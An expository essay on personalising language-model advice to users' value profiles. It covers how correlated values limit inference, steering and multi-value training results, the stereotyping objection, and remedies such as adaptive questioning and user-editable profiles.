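How much a system can learn about one value from another depends only on the size of their correlation. If tradition and conformity correlate at .6, learning one reduces the variance in the other by 36%, so the system can often skip a question about the other.

The sign matters when the two values conflict, because the system then needs to know which one the user puts first. That depends on the difference between the two scores, which has a variance of $2(1-r)$. Suppose that noise adds a variance of 0.25 to each standardised score. The share of the variance in the measured difference that is real is

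$$\frac{2(1-r)}{2(1-r) + 0.5}$$

This is 62% for values that correlate at .6 and 85% for values that correlate at −.4. The same questionnaire is therefore much less reliable at showing which of two positively correlated values a person puts first. A system could learn quickly that someone is traditional and dutiful, yet have little idea what that person would do if a family custom broke an official rule.

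Learning a user's values from their choices has the same weakness. If nearly every reply that respects custom also follows the rules, the user's choices show how much the two values matter together, but not how much each matters separately.

Opposed values are easier to rank because many choices set one against the other. But, as with Carla and Dev, those choices reveal only how much more someone cares about one value than the other, not how much they care about each.

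### A user who holds both

Suppose Farah's true self-direction score is 1. She keeps the religious fasts, cooks her grandmother's recipes, and insists on making her own decisions. She asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her to run the family shop.

A system with a single axis from tradition to independence would place Farah on the traditional side and encourage her to stay. If pushed towards independence, it would treat the shop as an obstacle to her career. A good reply would treat the decision as hers and help her keep her obligations, perhaps by planning visits for the festivals or asking whether a cousin could take over the shop. The system couldn't produce that reply from any position on the axis, because moving towards one end means moving away from the other.

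Users who are above average on two opposed values are common. If the two values have a correlation of −.4, 18% of people are above average on both, compared with 25% if the values were unrelated. In uncentred ratings, where even the most opposed values hardly correlate among Europeans, the share is about 24%.

A system that scores each value separately can record that Farah holds both, but it may still have difficulty acting on this. If it adds two value vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $c$, the sum has a component of $1 + c$ along each. Two similar values with a cosine of 0.4 strengthen each other, so the component along each is 1.4. It falls to 0.6 for two opposed values with a cosine of −0.4, and exactly opposite vectors cancel out.

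### Steering towards several values at once

Prompting produces a similar pattern. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, told ten models to answer as a person who valued or rejected two things at once, either strongly or slightly. Another model scored the replies by ranking them against texts of known intensity. When the two values were similar, their effects roughly added up, and the replies shifted in about the requested proportions. When the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one. Even when the prompt asked for strong rejection of both, one value often fell sharply while the other barely fell or rose slightly.

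When the prompt specified five values, the most strongly emphasised one largely determined the result. Strong universalism lowered conformity even when the prompt specified slightly more conformity. It also kept benevolence near neutral when the prompt specified strong rejection of benevolence. A system that strongly pursues a user's top value may therefore override the information it has about the user's other values.

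The evidence on pairs of values comes from only a few combinations in each theory, and the prompts shown in the paper limit replies to 100 words, which leaves little room to express two values. The models were also speaking as a person with those values rather than advising such a person.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested personalised advice from language models. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values from different higher-order groups conflict, and chose 152 varied value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. Language models judged how closely the ranking of values in replies from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) matched the user's own ranking, and how logical the replies were. The table shows the results.

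| What personalised the reply | Match with the user (rank correlation) | Logic (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | .292 | 3.64 |
| The user's priorities among the relevant values | .372 | 3.81 |
| The same priorities, plus value vectors | .478 | 3.16 |
| The same priorities, plus DPO training on each value | .522 | 3.41 |

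Demographic facts added almost nothing, while a few relevant values helped more than the whole profile. The difference was less obvious to people. When 51 readers compared ordinary replies with replies prompted by relevant values, they rated the latter only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale.

Under the best method, the match also varied with the user's top value, from .41 to .61, and was lowest for people who put self-enhancement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because valuing power and status conflicts with the model's cautious, helpful defaults.

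Their method promotes up to two values, so it could select both tradition and self-direction for Farah. But they expect each vector to also move the reply towards neighbouring values and away from opposed ones, which helps typical users but works against Farah because her two values are opposed. They acknowledge that values in tension may partly cancel. Comparing users who care about both sides of a scenario with users who favour one side would show how much this matters.

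### Training on several values at once

Some trade-offs come from the training method and may not reflect a conflict between the values. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, used DPO to train Llama 2 separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for either one reduced the other. They then combined the two models by adding a weighted mix of their parameter changes to the original model.

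They tried two improvements. A penalty during training made the two sets of changes less dependent on each other, and separate weights let the combined model take a large share of both, where the usual method makes the weights add up to 1. Higher scores are better:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Ordinary combination | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Separate weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
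| Penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Both scores rose with each improvement, so the ordinary method had made the conflict look worse than it was. The result for separate weights matters for users like Farah, because when weights must add up to 1, as in LoRe and the variational method, a system has to reduce the weight on tradition to increase the weight on independence. However, these scores came from small automatic reward models. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also compatible in most conversations, while power and universalism might be harder to combine.

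Another method, *VC-Soup* (2026), trains on examples that are consistent across several values before combining the models. This reduces interference, but these examples probably teach a model little about what to do when the values conflict.

Values with similar internal directions in a model may still trade off in training. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) found that the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness were somewhat similar, while those for harmlessness and honesty partly conflicted. Yet helpfulness and harmlessness were the pair that traded off when Xu and colleagues trained on them separately. The studies used different models and methods, so developers should measure the trade-off in the model they plan to release.

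### The stereotyping objection

If a system infers from Farah's devoutness that she will defer to her parents, it treats her as an example of a type. The guess may be wrong, and advice based on it could push her towards the type. Because it is the same few people who don't fit the pattern each time, they would keep getting advice suited to other people.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of 1,000 respondents. For five of the models, adding a demographic profile with facts such as age, education and occupation raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own by .03 to .27. But in those five models, the answers for 55% to 83% of people were closer to the centre of their demographic group than the person's real answers were. Answers from a randomly chosen member of the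 same group were closer to the centre about 50% of the time.

That measure can't distinguish stereotyping from sensible prediction. If a system knows only someone's group, its best guess is close to the group's centre, so an ideal predictor would score nearly 100%. Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered GPT-5.1's score from 81% to 32%, but its answers also became less accurate, and inaccurate answers tend to be far from the centre. Criticism is better justified when a system keeps relying on the group after the user has given it better evidence.

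Models respond to evidence that a person defies a stereotype, though not enough. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models inferred more about a person than the evidence supported. The rate was 45% for people who fitted a stereotype, with 13 percentage points due to stereotypes, and 37% for people who defied one, with 8 points due to stereotypes. The rest was fabrication, so removing stereotypes would leave most of the unsupported inferences.

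Defenders of inference can reply that a system with no information about a user also makes an assumption about them. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, the match between unpersonalised replies and users' values ranged from −.04 to .24 depending on the user's top value, so the default suited some people better than others. Inferring Farah's values from her own statements also treats her more as an individual than inferring them from her age or ethnicity would.

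Evidence can also correct a prior. Suppose the system asks Farah about independence, using a question with a reliability of .7, and her answer corresponds to a score of 1. Combining this answer with the prior moves the system's estimate from −0.8 to about 0.4, and a second such answer moves it to about 0.6. Without the prior, the estimates would be 0.7 and 0.8. One question therefore corrects most of the prior's error, but this only helps Farah if the system asks it before giving advice. The reply to the objection is convincing for a system that asks users about their values and updates its estimates from their answers, but weak for one that acts on its guess without telling the user.

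### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to ask about the value the system is least sure of. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a system that uses other users' complete profiles to learn how preferences correlate. After each answer, CAPE updates all its guesses about the user, then asks about either the most uncertain preference or the one that would reveal most about the others.

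The researchers scored replies on a scale from 0 (no information about preferences) to 100 (a complete profile). CAPE averaged 81 after five questions, compared with 76 for asking nothing and assuming average preferences. When the researchers removed the correlations, asking more questions raised the score above 76 very slowly. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question compared with asking at random, so most of the gain came from the correlations. The users were simulated and their preferences mostly concerned style, such as humour or formal definitions, so real people's values may be harder to infer.

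A system that asks about the values it is least certain of can also fail users like Farah. If it wrongly assumes that tradition and self-direction correlate at −.9, learning her tradition score appears to remove 81% of its uncertainty about self-direction. It will then ask about something else and may never detect the mistake. Occasionally asking about a value it has confidently inferred would prevent this, though most users would find the extra question unnecessary.

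A second remedy is to keep the uncertainty in a user's weights when choosing a reply. For someone with Farah's tradition score, the system should account for the 19% chance of above-average self-direction instead of treating the −0.8 estimate as certain. Suppose that advice to defer to her parents would please someone below average on self-direction and annoy someone above it. The advice is worth giving only if the harm in the second case is less than about four times the benefit in the first (81 divided by 19). Otherwise, the system should ask or give a more neutral reply.

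The variational method described earlier tracks this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues found that with only one answer from each new user in PRISM, it beat the best rival method by 1.9 percentage points, its largest lead. When they removed the part of training that discounts uncertain predictions, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%. The drawback for users is that a system that accounts for its uncertainty will give more generic replies at first.

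Developers could also learn separate correlations for each group, but small samples produce false patterns. If two values are unrelated in a group, a survey of 25 people will still show a correlation of −.2 or stronger about one time in six. With 100 people, this happens about one time in 40. Developers can reduce the problem by blending each group's estimate with the overall one and giving the group's estimate more weight as its sample grows. The system must still sort users into groups, which requires sensitive information, and the stereotyping objection again applies to anyone who differs from their group.

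Finally, a system can show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. Bose and colleagues recommend this in the CAPE paper, along with telling users when a reply relies on inference. If Farah corrects her self-direction score, the system should keep what she said about tradition and not lower her tradition score to restore the expected pattern. But many users will never check their profile, and some may accept a description because it sounds confident.

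Showing users a profile of their values also requires creating one, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the same information could help someone write messages tailored to persuade that user. They consider informed consent, which the user can withdraw, a precondition for using value profiles, whether the system collects them by questionnaire or infers them from behaviour. Under that standard, Farah could refuse to let the system infer her values, and it would have to learn them from what she chose to tell it.
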